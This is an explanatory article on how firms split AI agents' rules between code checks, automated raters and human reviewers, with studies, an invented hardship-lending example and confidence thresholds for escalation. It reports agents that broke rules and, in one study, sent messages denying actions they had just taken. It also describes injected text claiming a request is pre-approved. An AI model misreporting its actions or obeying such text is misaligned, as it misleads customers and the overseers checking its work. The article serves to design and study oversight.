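# Human review of AI agent rules that automated checks cannot settle

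## Rules, automated checks and human reviewers

In human review of AI agents, people check whether an agent has followed the written rules that govern its work. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools, such as sending a letter, issuing a refund or changing an account. It consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, often called a harness, which controls what text the model receives, which tools it can call and whether anything checks a call before it takes effect. Lenders, insurers and health-care providers already work under rules on how they treat people, and those rules apply equally when an agent does the work. Software can check compliance with some of these rules, but others use words like "adequate" and require a person's judgement.

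Here, a *rule* is a written requirement or prohibition on what the agent does once it is in use. Some rules come from a firm's own policy manual, but many come from outside. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, points out that a firm in a regulated field cannot choose its obligations or rephrase the hard ones, and that compliance is judged for each action rather than averaged across the system. A lender cannot make up for misleading one borrower by being clear with the next. One rule can contain several conditions, or *predicates*. Rhodes gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, which has one predicate about materiality and another about elapsed time.

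### Why an instruction is not enough

An agent usually follows a rule written into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) measured how often this fails, using a simulated retail bank whose rules paraphrase EU law on consumer credit, payments, data protection and related matters. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases with the bank's whole forty-section manual in the prompt, and code scored every case from the log of executed actions and sent messages. In 9.6% of cases, the agent did or said something that the manual forbade.

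The failures were concentrated in certain rules. Agents handled identity verification correctly every time, but they got only 67% of cases right on the customer's 14-day right to withdraw from a credit agreement, which requires counting days from the date of signing. Huyut also tried a version in which a second instance of the same model had to approve each action and message. Overall violations fell to 6.4%, but the withdrawal rule stayed at 67%, plausibly because the second instance miscounted the days in the same way. The models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, since Huyut wanted systems that a bank could host on its own premises. The 9.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for the strongest current models.

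An instruction also has to reach the model. When Huyut took the manual out of the prompt and gave the agent a search tool, the violation rate was 17.1% when the search never returned a relevant section and 10.3% when it did. An agent can also lack the facts it needs to follow a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper given everything the agent can see but break policy because compliance depends on a customer attribute or an earlier event that it cannot see. An agent that fully understands the rule "do not write to customers who have opted out" will break it if the opt-outs are in a database it never reads.

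Some studies report far higher failure rates. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, health care and three other regulated domains. The agents reached the right business result in 69.29% of 840 runs, but only 13.81% of runs also followed the required process. The test is strict because one missing disclosure fails the whole run, whatever its severity, and a language model supplies part of the verdict. The paper states that a failed run is not a finding of legal non-compliance. An earlier study, *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), found that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score had broken at least one procedural rule. The agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and its most common breach was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which may not affect the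 customer at all. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which rules a study counts. The more durable finding is that a correct result is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

### Three ways to check a rule

A *deterministic check* is code that always returns the same verdict, pass or fail, for the same record. It needs structured facts (amounts, dates, tool calls, flags) and a rule that somebody has already written as a comparison. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a common form, "policy as code", in which a program passes structured data to a policy engine and gets a decision back. Such an engine can determine whether the log contains a human review or a prohibited operation. It cannot supply a field that nobody logged or decide a claim that requires more than comparing two fields.

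Code checks are fast enough to run before an agent acts as well as afterwards. According to Rhodes, a code check takes microseconds, while a language model's judgement takes seconds and requires a paid call. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) turn policy documents into guard code that runs before each of the agent's actions. The main weakness of code checks is rigidity. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that code-based graders can reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern.

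An *automated rater*, usually called an LLM judge in the research literature, is a language model that scores an agent's conduct against a written rule. It needs more material than a check written in code does. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which presents a testing framework for agents written in Java, proposes giving the rater the agent's answer, the relevant evidence from the agent's tools and an explicit rubric, and asking for a structured verdict that cites the evidence. The rater in CXBench similarly goes through a checklist for the task and returns findings that each name the requirement, the judgement and the supporting passage in the record.

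A rater is useful because it can handle free text and paraphrase, but its verdict is an estimate. Two runs on the same case may disagree, and a run may produce no verdict because it times out or returns output that the surrounding software cannot parse.

A *reviewer* is a person who scores or approves an agent's conduct. The reviewer needs the rule, a readable record of the agent's conduct, enough knowledge of the field to apply the rule to that record, and time. The reviewer gives a verdict, preferably with a reason, and, if authorized, decides whether to allow, change or stop the action. Anthropic lists human grading as the "gold standard" for quality, but also as slow and expensive.

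Whichever method a firm uses, the record has to show what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that 26% of violations came with a message denying the action the agent had just executed. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would have marked those cases as correct refusals. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between an agent's closing message, "Your flight has been booked", and whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

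### Three kinds of human review

People can come into the process at different moments, and the moment determines what their work can achieve.

One option is to require human approval before an action. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) presents a system in which the agent writes code to carry out its next step, and the software scans that code for calls to sensitive tools, such as one that updates a database. If it finds such a call, execution pauses until somebody explicitly approves. An operator can also configure automatic approval, in which case no human review takes place. Because the reviewer sees the action before it is carried out, a refusal prevents the harm.

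Reviewers can also handle *escalated* cases, which are those that an automated check or rater sends to them. AgentTrustCI recommends escalation when the rater times out or returns a malformed answer. The software should mark the case "unassessed" and send it for review rather than count it as a pass. If the rater disagrees with a deterministic rejection, someone should investigate, and the rejection stands in the meantime. Escalation saves labour because reviewers read only the cases sent to them, but they never see a breach that the rater passes without escalating it.

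The remaining option is for the firm to sample finished cases. Reviewers score them against the rule, and the firm compares their scores with the results of its automated checks. Yu and colleagues have experts reassess selected runs to test the automated grading, but the experts do not set the reported verdict. Wu and Gong read all 600 records from their benchmark by hand and changed 32 labels, which revealed an error rate of 5.3%.

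Approval and escalation can stop or correct a single case. Sample scoring measures how well the system works, including on cases that nobody escalated. Neither can replace the other. Staff who approve every action by hand may still not know how often they approve one that breaks a rule. Scoring a few hundred cases a month may give a firm a good estimate of its error rate but do nothing for a customer whose case was outside the sample.

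### An invented lender and its four rules

Suppose that a lender uses an agent for hardship cases, meaning customers who say that they can no longer keep up their repayments. The lender, its rules and all its figures are invented for illustration. The agent reads the account, exchanges messages with the customer, proposes a repayment plan and sets it up. It handles 10,000 cases a month under four rules:

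1. No plan may run longer than 24 months.
2. The agent must not contact a customer outside permitted hours.
3. The agent must explain the plan's consequences adequately.
4. The agent must not press a customer who shows signs of vulnerability.

Code can settle the first rule. The tool call that creates a plan includes the plan's length, and a guard blocks the call if that number exceeds 24. The second rule takes slightly more work. Code can convert each outgoing message's timestamp to the customer's local time and compare it with a table of permitted hours, but the lender must hold the customer's time zone and decide what counts as contact (for example, whether an automatic receipt does). Once the lender has written those decisions down, the rule needs no further interpretation. Both rules are *mechanisable*, meaning that a fixed procedure settles them from recorded facts. They also closely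 resemble the date rules that Huyut's models had trouble with, which is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to code.

Code cannot fully check the rule on explaining consequences. It can confirm that the agent's message mentions interest and the customer's credit record, but a message can contain every expected phrase and still leave a borrower believing that interest stops during the plan. Whether the explanation was adequate depends on the plan, what the customer asked and what they seemed to have understood. Rhodes describes a firm that leaves such a question to code. Its program, set to find "material" conflicts of interest, will clear any disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and the firm then certifies compliance that nobody has assessed.

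The rule on vulnerability requires judging whether the customer showed signs of vulnerability and whether the agent pressed them. Code can read a vulnerability flag that staff set last year. It cannot infer much from a missing flag, because a customer may show vulnerability by mentioning a funeral in passing or by agreeing to everything without asking a question. Whether the agent pressed is no easier to judge, since a second reminder that an offer ends on Friday is useful to one customer and puts pressure on another. These last two are *judgement rules*, which require interpretation, weighing or a sense of degree to apply.

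Code can check a rule about what an agent says if the forbidden words are known in advance. Huyut's scoring code caught agents that disclosed another person's balance because it searched their messages for the number in its possible formats. The lender's four rules happen to divide into actions checked by code and words reviewed by people, but that division does not hold in general. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates on tool calls, also leaves policies about what an agent may say out of its scope.

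Most real tasks involve both rules that code can check and rules that need a rater's judgment. In a refund example from Anthropic's guide, code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, while a rater scores whether it explained the resolution clearly. Sharma and colleagues argue for separating the two kinds of rule explicitly, so that each is checked by the method that suits it.

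### What "fallback" means

Human review is a *fallback*, meaning that a person decides where no validated automated check exists. For the lender, a person applies the rules on explanation and vulnerability until the lender has shown that an automated rater can apply them.

A language model rater needs to be validated because almost any model will return a verdict if asked for one. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated flight-booking agent against 20 policies. Code checked 16 of them, and a language model rater helped to judge the other four, such as whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two people then labelled 208 instances of those four policies and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.985 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The rater matched their shared verdict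 in only 39.6% of instances, a kappa of 0.084, and none of the violations it flagged on explicit confirmation were real. Both labellers helped to write the paper, which may have made them more likely to agree with each other, but that hardly explains such a wide gap.

*TellOnce* (2026) is a system that learns rules for coding agents from users' corrections. Before it activates a check, it generates three to nine test cases, covering compliance, violation and situations where the rule does not apply, and the check must get all of them right. If a rule is clear but no reliable check passes, the rule stays in the agent's guidance but is not enforced. That may be tolerable for a programmer's preferences about code, but a lender would not know whether borrowers understand their plans unless a human reviewer checked. Nine test cases can also expose a broken check, but they are too few to show how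 often a working one errs across thousands of customers.

The fallback is expensive if a firm applies it to every case. Two judgement rules on 10,000 cases require 20,000 human decisions a month, so the lender has good reason to want a rater it can trust with the routine cases. AgentTrustCI suggests first running the rater as an advisory stage alongside the deterministic checks, recording how often it agrees with independent human labels, and only then letting it block a release.

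## Telling which rules need judgement

A firm has to decide whether code, an automated rater or a human reviewer will apply each of its rules. This is easier to decide one condition at a time, because a single sentence of policy often mixes arithmetic with judgement.

### Splitting a rule into predicates

Rhodes gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Once somebody has decided when the period starts and which public holidays count, code can check the deadline without further interpretation by counting the business days between when the firm learned of the conflict and when it sent the disclosure. Deciding whether the conflict is material still takes judgement. Whether an adviser's shareholding is material depends on the client, the advice and the size of the stake, and two competent compliance officers can disagree about it without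 either having made a mistake.

Splitting the rule also reduces the number of cases that need judgement. If the firm disclosed the conflict on the second day, it met its deadline whether or not the conflict was material. Code can clear disclosures made on time, so a reviewer has to judge materiality only when the disclosure was late or missing.

Whether a predicate is mechanisable depends on whether settling it takes interpretation, not on how difficult it is. As Rhodes notes, a fixed check can be tedious and a judgement can be obvious to anyone who reads the case. The need for interpretation depends on the predicate, so it is the same in every case. Deciding whether a conflict is material, for example, always calls for judgement, even though the answer varies from one conflict to the next. A firm can therefore classify each predicate once and reuse the classification.

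Lawyers draw a similar line between rules and standards, using "rule" more narrowly. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, whoever judges the driving decides what counts as reasonable. In a 1992 article, "Rules versus Standards", the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work each involves. A rule takes more work to draw up than a standard but less work each time somebody applies it. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that recurs thousands of times a month.

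That gives a firm a reason to rewrite its standards as rules. The invented lender could replace "explain the consequences adequately" with "mention interest and the customer's credit record", which code could check. But this changes the requirement, so the lender could do it in its own manual but not in a regulator's rule.

### How far compilation into code goes

Even where a predicate is mechanisable, somebody has to write code that applies it correctly. The compiler in *NOMOS* does most of this work automatically, in four passes:

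1. Parse. Ordinary code divides the policy into clauses and notes the section that each comes from.
2. Extract. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, each consisting of a condition and the tools that it restricts. The model must pick the condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared for the domain, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It repeats the exercise five times because its answers vary.
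3. Resolve. Code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, repairs or rejects candidates that could not work, and keeps only those that most of the five runs produced.
4. Materialize. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Once the agent is in use, a gate checks each proposed tool call against these rules without calling a model.

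The Resolve pass repaired or rejected 37% of 79 candidate rules for structural faults on the airline policy from a public customer-service benchmark, and 13% of 53 on the retail policy. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. In the airline domain, the model required the customer's confirmation for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed approval to look up a flight. After the compiler had also merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When the NOMOS team switched the checks off and compiled from a separate batch of candidates, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

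Structural checks do not catch a rule that runs correctly but has the wrong meaning. In a telecom test, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The team caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

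With the compiled rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls (those that alter a booking, an order or an account) in the airline domain, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The team measured violations against a separate, hand-written set of rules, so the results did not depend on the compiler's output. The rates cover only the 16 airline and 11 retail clauses in that set, and a clause missing from both sets is neither enforced nor measured. The airline agent also made fewer changes with the compiled rules in force, 116 compared with 353, but completed at least as many tasks.

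Even rules that look mechanical need some interpretation. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking, and the figures above assume one "yes" per change. If a single "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. A person has to choose one reading before code can apply it. Another clause, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", became a rule that also refused cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same error, and the team found it only by comparing the refusals with a language model's verdicts and the transcripts.

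The gate governs tool calls and not messages, so it leaves out much of a customer-service policy. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has language models score the transcript against them. It extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps for the same benchmark's airline domain. The two systems divide policies differently, so these counts do not show what share of the policy the ten compiled rules cover. One of the 68 output rules forbids subjective comments, and the tool reported a breach when the agent told a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". People could reasonably disagree about whether that remark breaks the rule.

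Rules still need interpretation when formal proof is used. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a formal specification of each rule, code that checks it, and a machine-checked proof that the code matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy. If the facts are in free text, a language model extracts them before the code runs, so the guarantee depends on that extraction. The paper identifies "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as policies that are especially hard to check reliably. A firm could specify a reply within 60 seconds, but someone would still have to judge whether 60 seconds is the right limit.

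### Over-claiming and under-claiming

*NOMOS* compiles only conditions from a list that a person has prepared, so somebody has already decided that code can evaluate them. When nobody has sorted a policy's conditions in advance, whoever sorts them can make two kinds of mistake. Rhodes uses *over-claiming* for treating a condition that needs judgement as one that code can evaluate, and *under-claiming* for the opposite mistake.

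Over-claiming produces missed violations without warning. Suppose the lender checks its rule on adequate explanations by searching each message for "interest" and "credit record". The search passes nearly all of the month's 10,000 cases, and every pass looks the same. No reviewer sees a case, because the code never marks one as uncertain. Escalating cases on which a rater has low confidence would not help, since no rater is involved.

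Under-claiming costs money, because the firm pays for a model call or a reviewer's time to compare two dates. Rhodes considers this the milder error because somebody can count the calls. He somewhat understates the harm. Language models also get dates wrong, as they did in Huyut's simulated bank, so sending arithmetic to a rater can let breaches through too. The bill does at least give someone a reason to look.

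Either error is more likely in a rule with many predicates. If a model classifies each predicate correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it classifies all the predicates in a ten-predicate rule correctly about 60% of the time.

### Whether a model can do the sorting

Rhodes tested whether language models can classify predicates reliably. He collected 832 predicates from six sources. Two were benchmarks chosen as clear cases, one of instructions that code can verify and the other of open-ended tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. Another two were regulatory texts, the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. The last two were the operating rules of a deployed credit agent and a synthetic set with known answers. Four models from three companies (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) classified every predicate,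 with no option to hedge.

The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases (kappa 0.92 to 0.99) but much less on the regulatory text (kappa 0.20 to 0.50). Of the 231 regulatory predicates, GPT-4o classified 41 as mechanisable and Llama classified 145. Llama and Sonnet tended to classify too many predicates as mechanisable, and GPT-4o and Opus tended to classify too few.

A model that is cautious about one set of rules may not be cautious about another, so choosing the most cautious model might not solve the problem. GPT-4o over-claimed on 1% of the regulatory predicates that needed judgement and on 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. All four models moved towards over-claiming on the agent's rules, plausibly because these rules mention database fields and so look like simple lookups. A fifth model, trained to reason before it answers, over-claimed on 92% of the predicates that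 needed judgement in the agent's rules, but it had only 14 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but the new agreement was often wrong. Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with eight worked examples, and the share of predicates on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. It stayed at 33% for the credit agent's rules. On the 71 predicates where the models newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time, whereas answering "mechanisable" every time would have scored 74.6%. A different set of eight equally correct examples produced a new consensus that was right 75.9% of the time. Almost all the mistakes were under-claims, so the longer instructions made the models more cautious.

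Some models labelled the same predicate inconsistently, which Rhodes offers as evidence against the idea that disputed predicates may just be ambiguous and would divide people too. When he wrapped the same predicate in different neutral text, Opus changed 33% of its labels on disputed predicates and 5% on undisputed ones, while GPT-4o changed 44% and 7%. Sonnet and Llama showed little or no such gap on that test, and Rhodes accepts that some predicates have no correct classification.

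A language model also supplied the labels that Rhodes treated as correct for the regulatory text. As a check, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. The models again agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all of them erred towards caution. They missed 45% to 85% of the rules that the person considered mechanisable and wrongly classified 3% to 18% of the others as mechanisable. The finding that models err in opposite directions therefore did not hold for these rules. Rhodes attributes the difference to classifying whole rules instead of predicates. The person classified 20 of the 53 rules as mechanisable, against 153 of the 231 regulatory predicates in the earlier labelling, as would be expected if many rules mix both kinds of predicate.

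### Testing the check instead of asking the model

Rhodes concludes that a model's opinion should not settle the classification. His procedure, COVER, has a model write the check that a predicate seems to call for, and then tests how that check behaves:

1. Several models classify the predicate independently. If all of them call it mechanisable, it becomes a nomination. COVER tries nominations first and moves on to other predicates while its budget lasts.
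2. A model writes a check, which consists of named values to read from the record and a rule that combines them. A model fills in the values for each case, and code applies the rule.
3. COVER rejects the check if it only hands the whole question back as a single value, such as "disclosure is adequate: yes or no".
4. Enough of the values must come from fields that the surrounding software writes and the agent cannot.
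5. Changing one of the values must change the verdict on at least one record. A check that passes everything fails here.
6. COVER rewords the records mechanically, without altering their meaning, and runs the check again. The verdict must stay the same.
7. If the check passes every test, code replaces the rater for that predicate. Otherwise the predicate stays with the rater. It also goes to the rater if a field is missing or the check crashes.

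An earlier version used a simpler test, which accepted a check if the check's verdicts matched those of a language model rater. It accepted 43 checks on predicates from the EU AI Act, and 79.1% of those predicates were truly mechanisable. For 16 of the 43, however, the rater had given the same verdict in every case, so a check that always returned that verdict would match it perfectly. Among the other 27, 66.7% of the predicates were truly mechanisable, close to the 62.2% among all the predicates on which the rater's verdict varied. The rater and the check can also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence of whether code can settle the question.

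The requirement about who writes a field matters most for rules that look easy to check. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code cannot check this rule by looking up the field, because the agent writes it. A value of "true" shows only that the agent recorded consent, so an agent that records consent wrongly will pass every time. Someone has to read what the customer said and judge whether, for example, "I suppose so" counts as explicit consent. The firm could instead have the customer press a button on its website and have the website store the result where the agent could not alter it. Code could then check that record.

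*NOMOS* applies a similar principle by taking facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. But a field may be unsafe even if the agent cannot write to it. The paper describes an attacker who sends a customer a small payment and so appears in the transaction history as a known counterparty. This satisfies a rule that allows transfers only to known counterparties.

Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates, using 36 synthetic records. When he required verdicts to survive rewording on only half the records, 66.7% of the accepted predicates were mechanisable, no better than the base rate of 67.1%. Requiring verdicts to survive on every record raised this to 85.0%, or 17 of 20. With so few predicates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the improvement could be due to chance. When he relied on unanimous agreement among the four models alone,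 41 predicates were accepted and 7 of them were wrong, a precision of 82.9%. COVER let in fewer errors but automated only about half as many predicates, and Rhodes reports that it missed the target he had set.

Three wrong classifications in 20 would be too many for a lender to automate without review, since each is an over-claim that repeats in every case. COVER's tests also miss a check that covers only part of its predicate. One of the agent's obligations has three clauses, but its check covers only one. The tests also don't reliably catch judgement hidden inside a value. In one check, a model had to decide whether the agent "gave restructuring advice". The model gave the same answer each time Rhodes repeated the question, but consistency does not make the question mechanisable. A person would probably spot both problems by reading the 20 checks.

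The evidence is thin in other ways. All 73 predicates come from one deployed credit agent. Rhodes counted 24 as judgement predicates, but only four are purely judgement, and the other 20 belong to rules that mix code and judgement. He is the paper's only author and constructed the records himself. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, so the error rates may not carry over to newer models. The tendency to mistake a named field for a settled fact seems more likely to last, because it comes from the wording of the rules.

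### Sorting rules by hand before deployment

Rhodes argues that agents meet too many predicates for people to sort in advance. US federal regulations contain over a million binding restrictions, and thousands may apply to a single firm. But he also argues that the classification depends on the predicate, not the case. If so, people need to classify each predicate only once, however many cases the agent handles, and his credit agent had 73 predicates. Rhodes himself concludes that regulated firms should decide before deployment which predicates need judgement.

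Hand sorting appears feasible at that scale. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, had pairs of people extract rules from policy documents and decide whether each was testable, meaning that an objective pass-or-fail check exists. After a training round of 30 items, the pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.76. This compares well with the models in Rhodes's study, although the texts and definitions differ. Experienced annotators needed five to eight minutes per rule, including time to record its scope, conditions and exceptions. At that speed, one person could sort 73 predicates in six to ten hours. Sorting 3,000 would take 250 to 400 hours, a large project but one a bank could staff.

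A firm cannot take its estimate of the mechanisable share of rules from another field. In the same study, a language model tagged 85.7% of the rules in the US health privacy regulation HIPAA as testable, but only 33.3% of those in Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act. "Testable" is also somewhat broader than "mechanisable", because Datla and colleagues accept a signed attestation as evidence, and code can confirm that an attestation exists but not that it is true.

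Rules need to be sorted into more than two classes, because a firm may have a clear rule but no dependable way to check it. *TellOnce* assigns each rule one of four outcomes. Code checks a simple requirement without conditions or exceptions, and a language model rates compliance with a rule that needs interpretation. A clear rule without a validated check remains guidance only, and an ambiguous rule stays inactive. When a check runs, it can return "unknown", which does not count as compliance.

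In *TellOnce*, a language model assigns the classes, and the rules are users' preferences about coding work. A lender would need to change the scheme so that people assign the classes and any rule without a validated check goes to a reviewer. The lender cannot switch off an ambiguous rule that a regulator wrote, so it has to settle on an interpretation, with legal advice if necessary, and have reviewers apply the rule until then.

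For the hardship agent, the sorted list might begin like this:

| Predicate | Evidence | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan runs for at most 24 months | Length in the tool call | Code, before the plan takes effect |
| The message went out within permitted hours | Server timestamp and customer's time zone | Code; a reviewer if the time zone is missing |
| The message states the correct monthly payment | Message text and plan record | Code; a reviewer if code cannot find the figure |
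| The explanation was adequate for this customer | Whole conversation | Reviewer, until the lender has validated a rater |
| The customer showed signs of vulnerability | Staff flag and whole conversation | Code if the flag is set; otherwise a reviewer |
| The agent pressed the customer | Whole conversation | Reviewer, until the lender has validated a rater |

Software can check that the monthly payment is correct, which is one part of the rule on adequate explanations. If this check is done separately, reviewers can concentrate on whether the customer understood instead of checking figures. If staff have set the vulnerability flag, the lender can treat the customer as vulnerable without further reading.

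Two people should classify each predicate separately and note which system writes each field that a check would read. If they disagree, the lender should treat the predicate as a matter of judgement, because an unnecessary review takes some time, while a mistaken claim that an automated check can settle the predicate can go unnoticed for months.

This approach works when the firm knows its rules before launch, the rules change slowly, and the firm controls the systems that produce the record. It is less practical for an agent that picks up new rules as it works, from individual contracts or, as in *TellOnce*, from users' corrections. For such an agent, it is safer to send any unsorted predicate to a reviewer by default. A firm also has to repeat part of the sorting when its software changes. If an upgrade lets the agent write the consent field that the website used to write, the existing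 check will still pass, but a pass will no longer be evidence that the customer agreed.

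## Choosing which cases go to a person

Once a firm has validated a rater for a judgement rule, the rater can decide routine cases and escalate the rest to a person. The firm then needs criteria for escalation that software can apply to each case, preferably before the agent acts.

### Grounds for escalation

The kind of rule comes first. Judgement rules produce most of the escalations, provided that the firm has not misclassified them as mechanisable.

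Another ground for review is how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers this way. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies an operator when it carries out medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter, letting only read-only operations proceed without approval and counting financial transactions and external communications as higher-risk. On that reading, a person would have to approve every message that the invented lender's agent sends, although the same page warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. Neither page offers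 evidence that its tiers work, so they are only a starting point.

The rater's uncertainty is also a ground, but how much uncertainty a firm can accept depends on the harm. Let *p* be the probability that the rater's verdict is wrong, *H* the cost of the resulting harm, *s* the share of such errors that a reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of one review. Escalation is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *c*.

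Suppose a review costs $10 and the reviewer catches every error. If a mistake would cost the customer $2,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.5%. If it would cost $50, the chance must be above 20%. These thresholds double if the reviewer catches only half the errors. A single confidence threshold for all actions will therefore send reviewers too many trivial cases or too few serious ones. This calculation does not apply to harms that a firm is not allowed to weigh against cost, such as unlawful discrimination.

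Novel cases also need a person, because a rater's past accuracy is weak evidence about cases unlike those it was tested on. Code can detect some of them, such as cases involving a product launched last month, a language absent from the test cases or a new version of the agent's model. It will miss a new kind of hardship that customers describe only in their own words. Escalating the first few hundred cases after any major change is a sensible precaution.

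Finally, the law sometimes requires a person to decide, no matter how confident the rater is. A customer's request for a person can also make this mandatory.

Any one of these grounds should be enough to send a case to a person. If software averaged them into one score, high confidence could cancel out a legal duty. AWS also recommends that ordinary code rather than a language model assign the risk tier. A model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent can be manipulated by it, for example by a claim that the request is routine and already approved. AWS accepts a model's assessment as an extra input if code rechecks it.

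### One hardship case from proposal to decision

Suppose that the lender has validated a rater for both its judgement rules and escalates any verdict with a confidence below 0.85. A borrower is two months behind. She writes that things have been difficult "since the funeral" and that she will take whatever the lender offers. The case then proceeds as follows:

1. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the agent proposes an 18-month plan at $310 a month and drafts a message explaining it. The message adds that the offer ends on Friday. The software holds both the plan and the message.
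2. Code confirms that the plan is within 24 months, that the time is within permitted hours and that the message states the right payment.
3. The rater passes the explanation with a confidence of 0.94. It also finds no pressure on a vulnerable customer, but with a confidence of only 0.71, so the software escalates the case.
4. The software saves a case file and notifies a reviewer. The file contains the proposed plan, the whole conversation, the agent's reasoning, the account data it used and the likely consequences.
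5. The reviewer reads the conversation and decides that the borrower is vulnerable and that the Friday deadline puts pressure on her. She removes the deadline, keeps the offer open for 30 days and asks a colleague to phone the borrower.
6. Code checks the amended plan and message again, since a reviewer's edit can also break a rule. The software then sends the message and records who decided, when and why.

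The usefulness of this review depends largely on the case file. AWS warns that showing a reviewer only the proposed action turns review into a formality. The plan in this example looks fine by itself, but the reason to change it is in the borrower's own words.

If a reviewer doesn't answer within a set time, AWS recommends passing the case to a second reviewer or a manager. If that person doesn't answer either, the software should apply a safe default, typically blocking the action. The lender might give the first reviewer four hours and the second until noon on Wednesday. If neither answers, the software must not create the plan, because treating silence as approval would let more plans through without review when the lender is short of staff.

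Blocking can do harm too. If the lender is due to collect the full instalment on Thursday, an unanswered request leaves the borrower with a failed payment and a fee. A safer default would be to hold off on creating the plan, suspend the collection and the fee, and tell the borrower that a person will reply. The lender has to authorise those steps in advance and make sure staff can reverse them. How often the agent uses this default depends on how long cases wait for a reviewer.

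A firm can reduce approval requests by letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern of action once, so that later matching actions proceed without a new request. The lender might do this for payment date changes of up to five days. AWS advises limiting each approval to specific commands and values, making it revocable, and never approving a whole class of operations without such limits.

### Setting a confidence threshold

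The lender's threshold of 0.85 is arbitrary. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows how to derive a threshold from human scores. In its experiments, a language model judges which of two texts is better. If the model's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger, more expensive model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. A firm could send those cases to a reviewer.

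For a single rater, the procedure is:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have scored. Most of the paper's experiments used 500.
2. Run the rater on each case and record its verdict and its confidence.
3. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance that the procedure will fail to meet it, δ. Both might be 10%.
4. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Among the calibration cases at or above it, count how often the rater disagreed with people, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true rate.
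5. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as the bound stays at or below α. Use the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound allows for chance in the calibration set. Suppose the limit on disagreement is 10% and 200 cases clear a threshold. If the rater disagrees with people on 16 of them, the observed rate is 8%, but the 90% upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements, the bound is just under 9% and the threshold passes.

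For a threshold λ chosen in this way, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(rater agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

In the experiments on judging summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the full system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. Setting GPT-4's threshold at 0.9, as if its confidence were accurate, met the target in only 42% of splits. Higher targets send more cases to people. With a 95% target, the system gave a verdict on 28.9% of cases, so about seven in ten would have gone to a reviewer.

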